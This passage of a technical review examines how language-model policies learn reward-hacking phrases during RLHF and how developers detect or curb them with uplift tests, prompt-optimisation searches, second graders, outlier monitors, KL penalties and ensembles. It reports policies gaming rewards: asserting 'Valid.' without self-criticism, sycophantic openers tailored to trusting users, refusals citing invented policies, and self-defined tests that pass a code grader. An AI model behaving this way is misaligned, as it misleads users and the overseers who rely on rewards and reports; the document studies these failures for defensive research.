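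An agent can find the right step without identifying the phrase. In the "feel free" run, the best agent was only five steps off and cited the phrase as evidence, but it called the problem length inflation. The other version of RHDA called it self-praise. All six runs contained hacking, so the test could not measure false alarms on healthy runs. Each run had only one planted bias, whereas real biases may overlap.

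### Adding and removing the phrase

Unlike counting how often a phrase appears, measuring its uplift can show whether it raises the reward or merely accompanies good answers. The average uplift over $n$ responses has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the individual uplifts.

In this invented example, a policy has started to open its responses with "Here is everything you need to know." The developer has eight responses to each of 250 prompts from step 50, and the same number from step 400. The table gives 95 percent margins.

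| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of responses with the opener, step 50 | 2% |
| Share of responses with the opener, step 400 | 35% |
| Score difference within prompts, step 400 | 0.42 ± 0.22 |
| Change from adding the opener to 200 responses | +0.30 ± 0.08 |
| Change from removing it from 200 others | −0.28 ± 0.08 |
| Change from adding "Here is a response to your question." | +0.05 ± 0.08 |
| Readers who find the version with the opener more helpful | 48% ± 7% |

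The rise from 2 to 35 percent gives a $z$ of 27, far more than chance would explain. Responses with the opener score 0.42 higher than others to the same prompt, and adding the opener to an unchanged response accounts for 0.30 of that. The rest may come from better content or from chance. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length raises the score by almost nothing, so length does not explain the opener's effect.

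The last row checks whether the opener is useful. Readers see 200 responses with and without it, in random order, and choose the more helpful version. They choose the one with the opener 96 times, or 48 percent, and the margin of error extends only to 55 percent. The reward model scores responses 0.30 higher with the opener, which predicts that readers would prefer it 57 percent of the time. The model therefore scores the opener higher than readers' choices justify.

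### Learning to guess what a reward model likes

The developer in this example already had a phrase to test. He and his colleagues trained a language model, RewardExplainer, to suggest what to test by reading two responses and guessing why one scored higher. It first learned to imitate guesses from GPT-4o. The researchers then ran their add-and-remove test on RewardExplainer's own guesses and trained it to prefer those that passed in both directions.

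After this training, 38 to 48 percent of its guesses passed, depending on the reward model and the size of the explainer, compared with 35 to 38 percent for GPT-4o. A pass on a single pair is weak evidence because a change of any size counts. If each direction were a coin flip, a meaningless edit would pass a quarter of the time.

In one example, the prompt states that FM systems are used for entertainment, then asks what is used for entertainment. Deleting the preamble "According to the statement" from a longer answer lowered its reward from 2.27 to 0.86. Adding it to the answer "FM system" raised the reward from −1.82 to −0.62, but the rewriting model also changed "system" to "systems", which may account for some of the gain. He et al. limit such unintended changes by having a model first mark the few words that express the behaviour, then edit around them. For a fixed opener, a program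 can avoid the problem by adding or deleting the exact words.

To find biases, the researchers kept a guess only if it passed in both directions and people had preferred the other response. From 50 pairs, they identified six patterns in one reward model:

- padding
- polished wording
- repeating the user's details
- adding related topics
- assertive wording
- numerical statements of confidence

Further training on examples of the discovered patterns improved three reward models' scores on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such tricks. The gains were only 0.4 to 3.1 percentage points larger than those from the same amount of ordinary preference data. He and colleagues did not train a policy, so it is unknown whether one would exploit these patterns.

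### Getting the exploit in plain words

The reward can also guide a search for exploits that nobody has guessed. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) used a method called GEPA, which improves a model's written instructions without changing its weights. One model attempts some tasks, then a stronger model reads the responses and their rewards and rewrites the instructions. If the new instructions lead to more reward, GEPA adds them to a pool for further revision. An exploit that works tends to end up in the instructions, where anyone can read it.

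In one of their three tasks, the model had to link two words through common phrases, then assess its own answer by listing reasons why each link might be invalid. An LLM judge read the whole response, so honest criticism could lower the reward. One set of optimised instructions told the model to state "Valid." confidently for every link and never to doubt its own answer. With these instructions, the model left out genuine self-criticism in 92 percent of its responses.

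Those instructions were 1,787 characters long, and much of the text was about unrelated matters. An automatic procedure cut them to 663 characters without lowering the reward, and it kept the line about "Valid." Deleting the hacking instructions reduced hacking on all three tasks, which is good evidence that they had caused much of it.

Biddulph and Carroll also used ordinary reinforcement learning on the same tasks. When models hacked often, a monitor given the optimised instructions detected the hack more consistently than one given the trained models' reasoning. Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many attempts at the tasks as the search for instructions. A developer could therefore run this search before training to find faults in a reward with relatively few attempts.

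The search won't find all such phrases. In two of the three tasks, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did, so training may discover tricks that the search misses. The stronger models were reluctant to propose hacks, and most experiments used explicit requests for them. All the experiments used Qwen3-30B for the tasks, and the hacks were simple enough to need no reasoning.

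Another limit, which matters more for stock phrases, is that optimised instructions need not mention something the model already does. In an earlier version of the word task, the model rarely criticised itself whatever its instructions were, so the instructions didn't need to forbid criticism. They could omit an opener like "Certainly!" for the same reason. To study a policy after training, Biddulph and Carroll showed the stronger model that policy's responses and rewards and asked for instructions that would reproduce its behaviour. This could help expose a learned opener that the original model seldom used.

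### Comparing two graders

A second grader can reveal reward hacking when nobody has identified the trick. The statistic is the average gap between the training reward and the second score at each step $t$:

$$G(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[r_{\text{train}}(x_i, y_i) - r_{\text{second}}(x_i, y_i)\big]$$

Both scores must be on the same scale. If the training judge's average rises from 6.0 to 7.5 while the second judge's stays at 6.1, the gap grows from −0.1 to 1.4. This could mean that the policy is exploiting the training judge, or that the second judge can't detect a real improvement. Measuring how much a suspected phrase raises each judge's score helps to distinguish between these explanations.

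The comparison works only if the second grader doesn't share the first one's bias. If both scores contain the same bias $B$, the gap between them is $(r_{\text{true}} + B) - (r_{\text{true}} + B) = 0$, however much the trained model exploits the bias. In the runs by Liu and colleagues, refusals that cited a made-up policy fooled the larger second judge too.

Choosing a grader from another developer may reduce the overlap, but hiding the suspicious text from the grader is more direct. In the word task, Biddulph and Carroll used a second judge that was given the chain of words without any commentary, and so without the word "Valid." They averaged its score with one for genuine self-criticism. The instructions with the line about "Valid." scored 0.63 with the training judge but 0.24 on this stricter measure. The gap reflects both invalid chains and missing self-criticism, so it doesn't show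 how many invalid chains the training judge accepted.

The commentary can be hidden from the grader when a program can separate it from the answer. Programs often can't do this for an essay or a letter. The alternative is to change the grader's instructions, as *OPD Before RL* did when it regraded responses without giving credit for claims.

### Outliers inside the reward model

A response that exploits the reward may have an unusual representation, the list of numbers that a reward model computes from a response before scoring it. A statistical test can then flag the response without separately judging its quality. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) develops such a test for a reward model called InfoRM. To make InfoRM ignore features irrelevant to people's preferences, its training rewards it for predicting people's choices and penalises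 it for keeping other information about the response.

To use the test, the developer first collects responses from before reinforcement learning and computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of their representations. The distance of a new response with representation $s$ is

$$d^2 = (s - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (s - \mu)$$

The squared Mahalanobis distance, $d^2$, measures how far a point is from the average relative to the usual variation in that direction. Suppose the representation has two independent numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.2. A response that differs from the average by 1 in the first number has a $d^2$ of 1, which is ordinary. The same difference in the second number gives a $d^2$ of 25.

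If the original representations follow a normal distribution, $d^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability that an ordinary response would have a $d^2$ at least as large. In two dimensions, for example, the probability of a $d^2$ above 25 is about four in a million. The test flags a response if its probability is below 0.01, and the share of flagged responses measures how severe the hacking is.

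Miao and colleagues tried this with four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and fifteen datasets. Responses that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking were consistently far from the original responses, while the trained policies' other responses stayed close. The share of flagged responses was low early in training and rose sharply later. InfoRM can also monitor a policy trained with an ordinary reward model.

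The test depends on InfoRM's representations. In an ordinary reward model, outliers didn't reliably correspond to hacked responses, so a developer can't simply apply the formula to an existing model of that kind. Two simpler distance measures also failed to separate hacked responses clearly. The researchers also transformed the data to make hacked responses stand out more and filtered extreme examples out of the original sample. Such filtering reduces the estimated spread, so the test may flag more than 1 percent of ordinary responses.

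The results also may not carry over to a short compliment before a good answer, because GPT-4's labelling instructions counted excessive caution, off-target answers and repetitive text as hacking. A phrase that was already common before training might never look unusual, because it would be part of the original distribution. A flagged response comes without an explanation, so someone still has to read it to find the phrase.

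### Paraphrases and phrases for particular users

A policy can spread one exploit over many wordings. If 35 percent of responses contain a self-assessment, divided evenly among 50 wordings, each wording appears in only 0.7 percent of responses, and a count of exact phrases could easily miss the change. The remedy is to count phrases with the same meaning together, using a group of patterns or a language model that labels each response.

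People can do such labelling consistently once they know what to look for. Five of the CHERRL researchers labelled the rewarded feature as absent, emerging or dominant in 120 responses from four runs, without knowing which training step each response came from. On average, two labellers agreed on 85 percent of the responses, and only one response received both "absent" and "dominant". But the labellers had a definition of the feature, which a developer facing an unknown exploit would not have.

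An exploit may also appear only for certain prompts. In another of Biddulph and Carroll's tasks, users asked about delusional ideas. The reward was higher for agreement if the user's history showed uncritical trust in AI, and for a sensible answer if it showed scepticism. One set of optimised instructions told the model to begin with "Absolutely" or "Yes" for trusting users, and with words like "I'm so sorry you're feeling this way" for sceptical ones.

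Averages can hide an opener of this kind. If a phrase raises the reward by 1.0 on 5 percent of prompts and has no effect on the rest, its average uplift is 0.05. With 200 prompts and the same spread as in the worked example, the margin is 0.08, so the result looks like chance. Testing 200 prompts of the kind where the phrase works would make the effect obvious. Developers should break down the counts and the uplift by topic and by type of user, though they may not think of the grouping that would reveal the effect.

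### False alarms on useful caveats

Good advice can trigger the same tests. If a policy learns to tell patients which symptoms need a doctor, that advice becomes more frequent, appears in high-scoring responses and has a positive uplift.

Numerical uncertainty is one of the six patterns that He and colleagues identified as potential reward hacking, but it can also help the user. In their example, a user asks what performance to expect from a system they think will be about 70 percent accurate, with variation of about 2 points between runs. The suspicious answer adds "roughly 80–90% confidence", a figure with no basis in the question. An answer of "68 to 72 percent" would be useful, but a detector that flags all numerical uncertainty would treat both answers as hacking.

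The filter behind the list can also produce this mistake. It requires that people preferred the other response, but they may have done so for a reason unrelated to the caveat, such as a factual error in the response that contained it.

A better test measures how much a caveat raises the reward on two sets of prompts, one where an expert thinks it belongs and one where the expert thinks it doesn't. With a sound reward, a warning about numbness would raise the score of an answer about neck pain but not of one about stale bread. If the increase is about the same in both sets, the wording is raising the reward whether or not anyone needs the warning.

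## Does a KL penalty prevent them?

A KL penalty can suppress a phrase that the reference model almost never writes, but it only weakly discourages a short opener that the model already uses occasionally. A penalty strong enough to block the opener also blocks useful changes that are equally rare and earn the same reward. In experiments, the penalty has sometimes failed to stop reward hacking and sometimes prevented it, though in one case it also prevented much of the learning.

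### How far one phrase spreads

The penalised objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. At its maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total. The quantity $r(x,y) - \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ must therefore be the same for every response to a prompt, which gives

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

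Suppose the reference model starts a share $p_0$ of its responses with a certain phrase. The phrase adds $\Delta$ to the reward of any response and doesn't change what follows. Every response with the phrase then gets an extra factor of $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, and the phrase's new share is

$$p = \frac{p_0\, e^{\Delta/\beta}}{1 - p_0 + p_0\, e^{\Delta/\beta}}$$

The table gives the new share for an uplift of 1.

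| Share in the reference model | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.07% | 1.5% | 69% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 6.9% | 60% | 99.6% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 45% | 94% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Halving $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.1 changes the rarest phrase from occasional to frequent. A policy that always uses the phrase has a KL divergence of $\ln(1/p_0)$, or about 9.2 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The length of the answer doesn't matter, because after the phrase the policy can go back to the reference model's probabilities. The penalty for always using the phrase is 0.92 at $\beta = 0.1$, less than the uplift of 1, and 1.84 at $\beta = 0.2$.

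The formula assumes that training reaches the optimum. A real run may end before the policy has written a rare phrase often enough to learn it. The formula also assumes that a phrase raises the reward equally for every response, so a phrase that works only on medical questions needs a separate calculation for those questions.

Calculating the effect for only one wording of a self-assessment makes the KL penalty look stronger than it is. If 50 ways of saying "this answer is complete" each have a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the same reward uplift, their combined share is 0.5 percent. At $\beta = 0.2$, that share rises to 43 percent, while a single wording would reach only 1.5 percent.

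The scale of the reward also matters. The GRPO objective that Liu and colleagues give subtracts the penalty from a term based on advantages, which GRPO has already divided by the standard deviation of scores in the group. If an opener is the only difference within a group, responses with and without it have advantages at least 2 apart, however small the raw uplift. With 2 in place of $\Delta$, the rarest phrase in the table reaches roughly 69 percent at $\beta = 0.2$. When scores vary a lot for other reasons, the gap in advantages is much smaller. An uplift of 0.1 among scores with a standard deviation of 1 multiplies the phrase's odds by only 2.7 at $\beta = 0.1$.

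### Real gains pay the same price

Suppose that the reference model includes a helpful worked example in 1 of 10,000 responses, and that the example deserves the extra point of reward it earns. At $\beta = 0.2$, the share of responses with such an example also stops rising at 1.5 percent. Apart from $\beta$, the formula depends only on the original probability and the uplift, so any choice of $\beta$ limits a helpful feature exactly as much as an unhelpful one with the same rarity and uplift.

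Useful changes may often be rarer than useless ones, because a correct derivation, for example, needs many particular tokens in the right order. Suppose the reference model includes the derivation in one in a million responses and "Great question!" in one in a hundred, and each adds 1 to the reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, the derivation appears in 2.2 percent of responses after training and the compliment in 99.6 percent.

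There is some evidence that a tight KL limit favours simple features. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and found that policies with a smaller KL budget relied more on simple features such as length. It didn't measure stock phrases, but an opener is at least as simple a feature as length.

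### Runs where the penalty failed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the best-known early test. They used a large reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then trained policies from the GPT-3 family against the smaller models. As training went on, the large model's score for the policies first rose and then fell.

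With a KL penalty, policies got more reward from the training model at any given KL divergence, but they scored no better on the larger model, where the score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty therefore worked like stopping training early. It kept the policy from going past the peak in the larger model's score, but a run without the penalty would have passed through an equally good point. A developer has to know roughly where the peak is to use either method. The researchers warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

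Gao and colleagues also note that a very small, well-targeted change can greatly alter a policy's behaviour within a small KL budget. A stock opener is one such change.

In a more recent test, Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B against a Qwen3 judge with 14 billion parameters, the largest of their judges that gave scores without reasoning. They used KL penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All five policies showed similar reward hacking when gpt-oss-120b graded them.

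They report high rewards from the training judge when the penalty's weight was larger than 0.01. This is puzzling, because a heavier penalty should make high rewards harder to reach. They may have meant smaller than 0.01. The finding that every run hacked doesn't depend on this.

The adoption formula suggests why these weights did so little. At 0.1, the heaviest weight tested, an advantage of 1 multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000. A weight of 0.5 or 1 might have stopped the hacking, but it might also have stopped the learning. The test also didn't cover the reasoning judges, so it doesn't show whether a penalty would have prevented the refusals with invented rules.

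### Runs where it helped

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found a large benefit in one setting. They trained small Qwen2.5 policies on grade-school mathematics problems. The reward came either from a fixed rule or from a 1.5-billion-parameter LLM judge, which was shown the correct answer and gave a mark from 1 to 5. The table shows how many test problems each policy solved.

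| Reward and policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| LLM judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Fixed rule, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Fixed rule, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |

The 0.5B results after training are averages of three runs.

Without a KL penalty, the policies trained with the judge learned to write excessive brackets and made-up HTML tags. The reference model would rarely write such strings, so a KL penalty strongly discourages them. But with the fixed rule, where the reward was sound, the penalty lowered the smaller policy's result from 52.1 to 44.2 percent.

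Ackermann and colleagues used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the spread of scores, so their KL penalty was weighed against the raw reward. This may be one reason the penalty worked better than in Liu and colleagues' runs, though the tasks, judges and policies also differed.

Gradient regularisation, the method in the last column, penalises steep regions, where a small change to the policy's weights changes the reward a lot. The researchers argue that hacks often sit on narrow peaks of the reward. They warn that the method could favour a flat region where the reward is wrong. An opener that earns a similar bonus on almost any answer might be such a case.

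*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a programming experiment in which a KL penalty also stopped hacking completely. The grader was a program, not a learned reward, and it accepted any solution that defined its own test function, as long as the function ran without an error. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B under a system prompt about programming and measured hacking under the same prompt.

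| Training | Correct | Hacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| GRPO | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 40.7% | 0.0% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty under the default prompt only | 44.2% | 0.2% |

The ordinary penalty, with a weight of 0.05, removed the hacking but also about two thirds of the gain in accuracy. The formula predicts this when the exploit and the useful changes are both rare. Accuracy varied by several points between runs, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

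In the last row, the researchers calculated the penalty from responses written without the programming prompt, which left the policy freer to change under the prompt used in training. They suspect that this penalty discouraged hacking in general, so reinforcement learning had fewer examples of it to reinforce. The method would help less when a developer trains a chat assistant under its default prompt, because the penalty would then be nearly the same as one calculated from responses to the training prompt.

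Many recent training runs have no KL penalty. Liu and colleagues left it out of their main experiments, and Gao and colleagues set it to zero except when testing it. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. A fixed rule gives a policy fewer errors to exploit than a learned reward does, so the choice made for GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 is a weak reason to drop the penalty when the reward is learned.

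### When a few responses have enormous rewards

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as its size grows. They treat the learned reward as the true value of a response plus an error. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model, while its responses are no better than the reference model's.

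Suppose the reference model's chance of getting a reward above $t$ is $t^{-3}$. A policy could produce responses with rewards above 1,000 one time in 1,000 and otherwise behave like the reference model. Its average reward would rise by about 1.5, with a KL divergence of only about 0.013 nats. If it instead produced responses with rewards above a million one time in a million, the gain would be the same and the divergence would fall to about 0.00003 nats.

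Stock phrases don't work this way, because they add a modest amount to the reward of many responses, and a judge that marks from 0 to 9 can't give any of them an enormous reward. Kwa and colleagues also found that the rewards from two open reward models looked light-tailed. The best string from their search was so improbable that using it in 1 percent of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Always using an opener that originally had a probability of 1 in 10,000 would add about 9.2 nats.

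The theory is more encouraging when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. If true value has no upper limit, then the true value at the optimum grows without limit as the penalty weakens. A model could still start every response with "Great question!" under this guarantee, since the opener needn't make the answer worse. The researchers doubt that real errors are independent, and suggest that dependence explains why quality eventually fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

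### Other penalties

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend replacing KL divergence with chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1\right]$$

KL divergence uses the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model, so it grows slowly as responses become less likely under the reference model. If a policy always uses a phrase that the reference model uses with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the KL divergence is 9.2 and the chi-squared divergence is 9,999.

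Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, after scaling, the true reward improves by at least the improvement in the learned reward minus a term proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. This term shrinks as the two rewards become more closely correlated under the reference model. Their objective therefore subtracts $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the learned reward, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

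If a phrase is the only thing that changes, both its gain and this penalty grow in proportion to its increase in share. The optimum is then all or nothing, and the phrase takes over only if

$$\Delta > \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, a phrase found in 1 of 10,000 responses needs an uplift of 10. One found in 1 of 100 needs about 1, and one found in 1 of 10 needs only 0.33. The penalty is much stronger on rare phrases, but it doesn't stop common openers, and it sets the same threshold for rare improvements as for rare tricks.

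In their test with language models, a larger reward model supplied the true reward. The starting policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced the score to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.94. Both penalties prevented the collapse, and the difference between them was smaller than the variation between the KL runs. The researchers used the true reward to choose the best strength for each penalty, but a developer usually can't observe that reward.

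A developer can also update the reference model during training. Ackermann and colleagues replaced it with the current policy at regular intervals, and they show that the optimum after $i$ rounds is the same as with a penalty of $\beta/i$. In theory, a phrase can therefore become more common with each round. With $\beta = 0.2$ and an uplift of 1, our rare phrase would reach 1.5 percent in the first round, 69 percent in the second and 99.7 percent in the third. A stronger reward model scored the summaries higher with resets in three of four comparisons. They attribute the improvement to flatter regions of the reward, but they didn't track particular phrases.

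*GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators, applies the penalty only where the reward is uncertain. This avoids slowing learning where the reward seems reliable, but it would not penalize an opener that the reward model scores highly with low uncertainty.

In *(N, K)-Puzzle*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a small model on arithmetic puzzles and found that a strong KL penalty hindered learning and a weak one let performance drop. They proposed a firm limit instead, restricting the policy to the reference model's most probable tokens at each step. This could rule out gibberish, but it would often permit "Certainly!" as an opening.

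### Slower spread and an early warning

Even a penalty that can't keep a phrase out can slow it down. Once the phrase's share has risen from $p_0$ to $p$, the remaining incentive to use it more is

$$\Delta - \beta \log \frac{p\,(1-p_0)}{(1-p)\,p_0}$$

At the start, the incentive equals the full uplift, so the penalty doesn't weaken the first rewards. For our rare phrase at $\beta = 0.1$, the incentive falls to 0.54 when 1 percent of responses contain the phrase, and to 0.30 at 10 percent. The phrase still ends up in most responses, but developers have more time to notice it.

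KL divergence is also useful as a measurement, even with $\beta$ set to zero. Zhao and colleagues reported in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that divergence surged when a policy collapsed into openers, but this did not happen in a run that stayed healthy. A bare opener is easy to detect this way because the reference model is very unlikely to end a response straight after "Thought Process:".

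An opener in front of a normal answer is harder to detect. Suppose the reference model starts 1 in 5,000 responses with "Great" and continues with "question!" half the time. A policy that always opens with "Great question!" adds 8.5 nats of KL divergence at the first word and 0.7 at the second, but nothing afterwards. Averaged over 500 tokens, that is only 0.018 nats per token, which could be mistaken for ordinary drift because KL divergence also rises during healthy training. Plotting the divergence at each token position would show a spike at the start of the response.

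## Do reward ensembles prevent them?

A reward ensemble combines the scores of several reward models or judges into one reward. It can keep a language model from learning a phrase that only some members overrate, but a phrase that all of them overrate still raises the reward. In experiments, ensembles have reduced reward hacking without eliminating it, and the habits that remained were often stylistic.

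### Ways to combine scores

The simplest rule is to take the mean. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared it with two more cautious rules. One takes the lowest score, and the other subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$r_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i \qquad r_{\text{min}} = \min_i r_i \qquad r_{\text{penalised}} = r_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\, \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} (r_i - r_{\text{mean}})^2$$

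Here $r_i$ is the score from member $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 worked best in their tests. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) subtracted the standard deviation instead of a multiple of the variance, and also tried the median score.

Suppose four reward models give a plain answer the same score, and we then add "Great question!" to it. The table shows how much the combined reward changes in two invented cases.

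| Rule | All four reward the opener (0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0) | Only one rewards it (1.0, 0, 0, −0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Median | 1.00 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | −0.20 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Mean minus the standard deviation | 0.93 | −0.27 |

The opener raises the reward under every rule for combining scores when all four reward models share the bias. When only one has it, taking the minimum score makes the opener lower the reward, while taking the mean still lets it raise the reward by 0.2.

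The remaining uplift of 0.2 can still matter, because under GRPO it produces the same advantages as an uplift of 1 if the responses in a group are otherwise equally good. The reduction helps more with a KL penalty on the raw reward. By the formula for how far a phrase spreads, with $\beta = 0.1$, an opener that initially appears in 1 of 100 responses reaches 99.6 percent of them with an uplift of 1, but only 6.9 percent with an uplift of 0.2.

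Taking the minimum score works less well if the models disagree about the plain answer. Suppose they score it 3, 5, 5 and 5, and only the first model rewards the opener, by one point. The minimum then rises from 3 to 4, so the opener still raises the reward by the full point. Reward models can easily differ like this because their training doesn't fix a zero point for their scores. To reduce these differences, Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

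Training on the lowest score in an ensemble can also discourage useful text, such as a necessary medical warning that raises the score from three models by 1 but lowers the score from the fourth by 0.2.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each member's error into a part $c$ that all members share and a part $u$ of its own. If these parts are independent, the mean of $J$ members has an error with variance

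$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{e}) = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}$$

and the average disagreement between members is

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u)$$

Adding reward models to an ensemble reduces the error that differs between them, but not the error they share. Shared error doesn't make the models disagree, so penalizing disagreement can't reduce it either.

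Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can find an error that every member shares from the members' scores alone. An opener that every member overrates by 1 point gets the same scores as a sentence that makes the answer 1 point better. To tell them apart, a developer needs outside evidence, such as readers' choices or known answers.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a matching result for the trained policy. If the ensemble's members are unbiased, adding more of them leads to the policy that the true reward would produce, but if they share a bias, adding more leads just as surely to the policy that suits the bias.

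### Two early studies with different conclusions

Coste and colleagues reported the most favourable early result for ensembles. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller ones on its choices. The five members of each ensemble differed only in random seed, which changed the order of the training data and the starting values of the output layer. In some runs, the researchers flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

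They first used the ensembles to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses to each prompt. Ensembles improved the final true score over that of a single reward model by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. As the number of responses grew, the true score never fell with the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did fall with the mean when the labels were noisy.

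In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 to stop it completely. This small penalty did not noticeably reduce performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested more varied ensembles and were less optimistic. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, and fine-tuned each one five times for every task. This gave them 25 reward models per task and size, so they could compare ensembles of five models with different pretraining against ensembles of five that shared it. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, helping users in dialogue, and writing summaries faithful to a source document.

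The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores diverged on responses that a trained policy wrote, especially between models with different pretraining. When two such models each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time.

This diversity helped. When the largest reward models picked Reddit summaries, those chosen by an ensemble with different pretraining seeds beat the starting policy's summaries in 90 percent of comparisons. The figure was 87.3 percent for an ensemble that differed only in fine-tuning seeds and 85.3 percent for the average single model. The rule for combining the models' scores made little difference, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

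The researchers then looked for habits in policies trained by reinforcement learning against the mean of five differently pretrained models. They found several that the ensemble had not prevented:

- In dialogue, about half of the responses contained lists, compared with about 8 percent in the preference data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest sequence they shared with the original post doubled too.
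- Summaries trained for faithfulness became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

None of these is a stock opener, though the lists come closest because a list, like an opener, fits almost any question. An imbalance in the preference data is an unlikely cause of the lists, since they were about equally common in preferred and rejected responses. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moved so far from the training data that all the reward models made the same error. The reward models may also share a bias from pretraining, since a new seed changes the sample of web text but not the kind of text.

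The two papers differ in tone partly because they used different data. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, which favours no particular style. Eisenstein and colleagues used people's choices, which can contain tastes that every member of the ensemble learns.

The measure of success matters at least as much. Coste and colleagues relied mainly on the large reward model's score, so if that model gave lists higher scores, a policy that added lists would have seemed to improve. Eisenstein and colleagues counted the lists, and they also found more reward hacking when the grader was PaLM 2, which was not trained on their preference data, than when it was a larger reward model that was. Their result is more relevant to stock phrases.

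### Averaging the weights

An ensemble of ten reward models needs about ten times the memory and computation of one. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoid this by merging the models themselves:

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \phi_m$$

Here $\phi_m$ is the full list of weights in reward model $m$. The researchers fine-tune one pretrained model several times, varying the learning rate, the order of the data and other settings, then average the fine-tuned models weight by weight. This would fail for networks trained separately from scratch, but shared pretraining keeps the fine-tuned models' weights close enough for averaging to work. The merged model takes the same compute to run as a single reward model.

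In summarisation, a policy trained with the merged reward model beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4 percent of comparisons, according to the study's automatic measure of preference. Merging more models also delayed the collapse in quality.

Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging keeps what the separate runs have in common and weakens what each one memorised from wrong labels. That helps with random errors, but all the runs may share a bias towards a stock phrase, and averaging would then preserve it.

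In *Alignment Tampering*, for example, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) fine-tuned a policy to answer prompts containing "can you" with either good responses that kept mentioning "AI" or poor responses that didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked the policy's responses, and the best and worst for each prompt became a preference pair. Only the preferred response mentioned "AI" in 41 percent of pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.12 percent.

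The researchers trained reward models on these pairs, then tested them on 1,000 new prompts, each with two responses similar in content, one with the keyword and one without. They also tested four public reward models trained on other data.

| Reward model | Scored the "AI" version higher |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained on the tampered pairs | 76.9% |
| Weight-averaged, trained on the tampered pairs | 96.8% |
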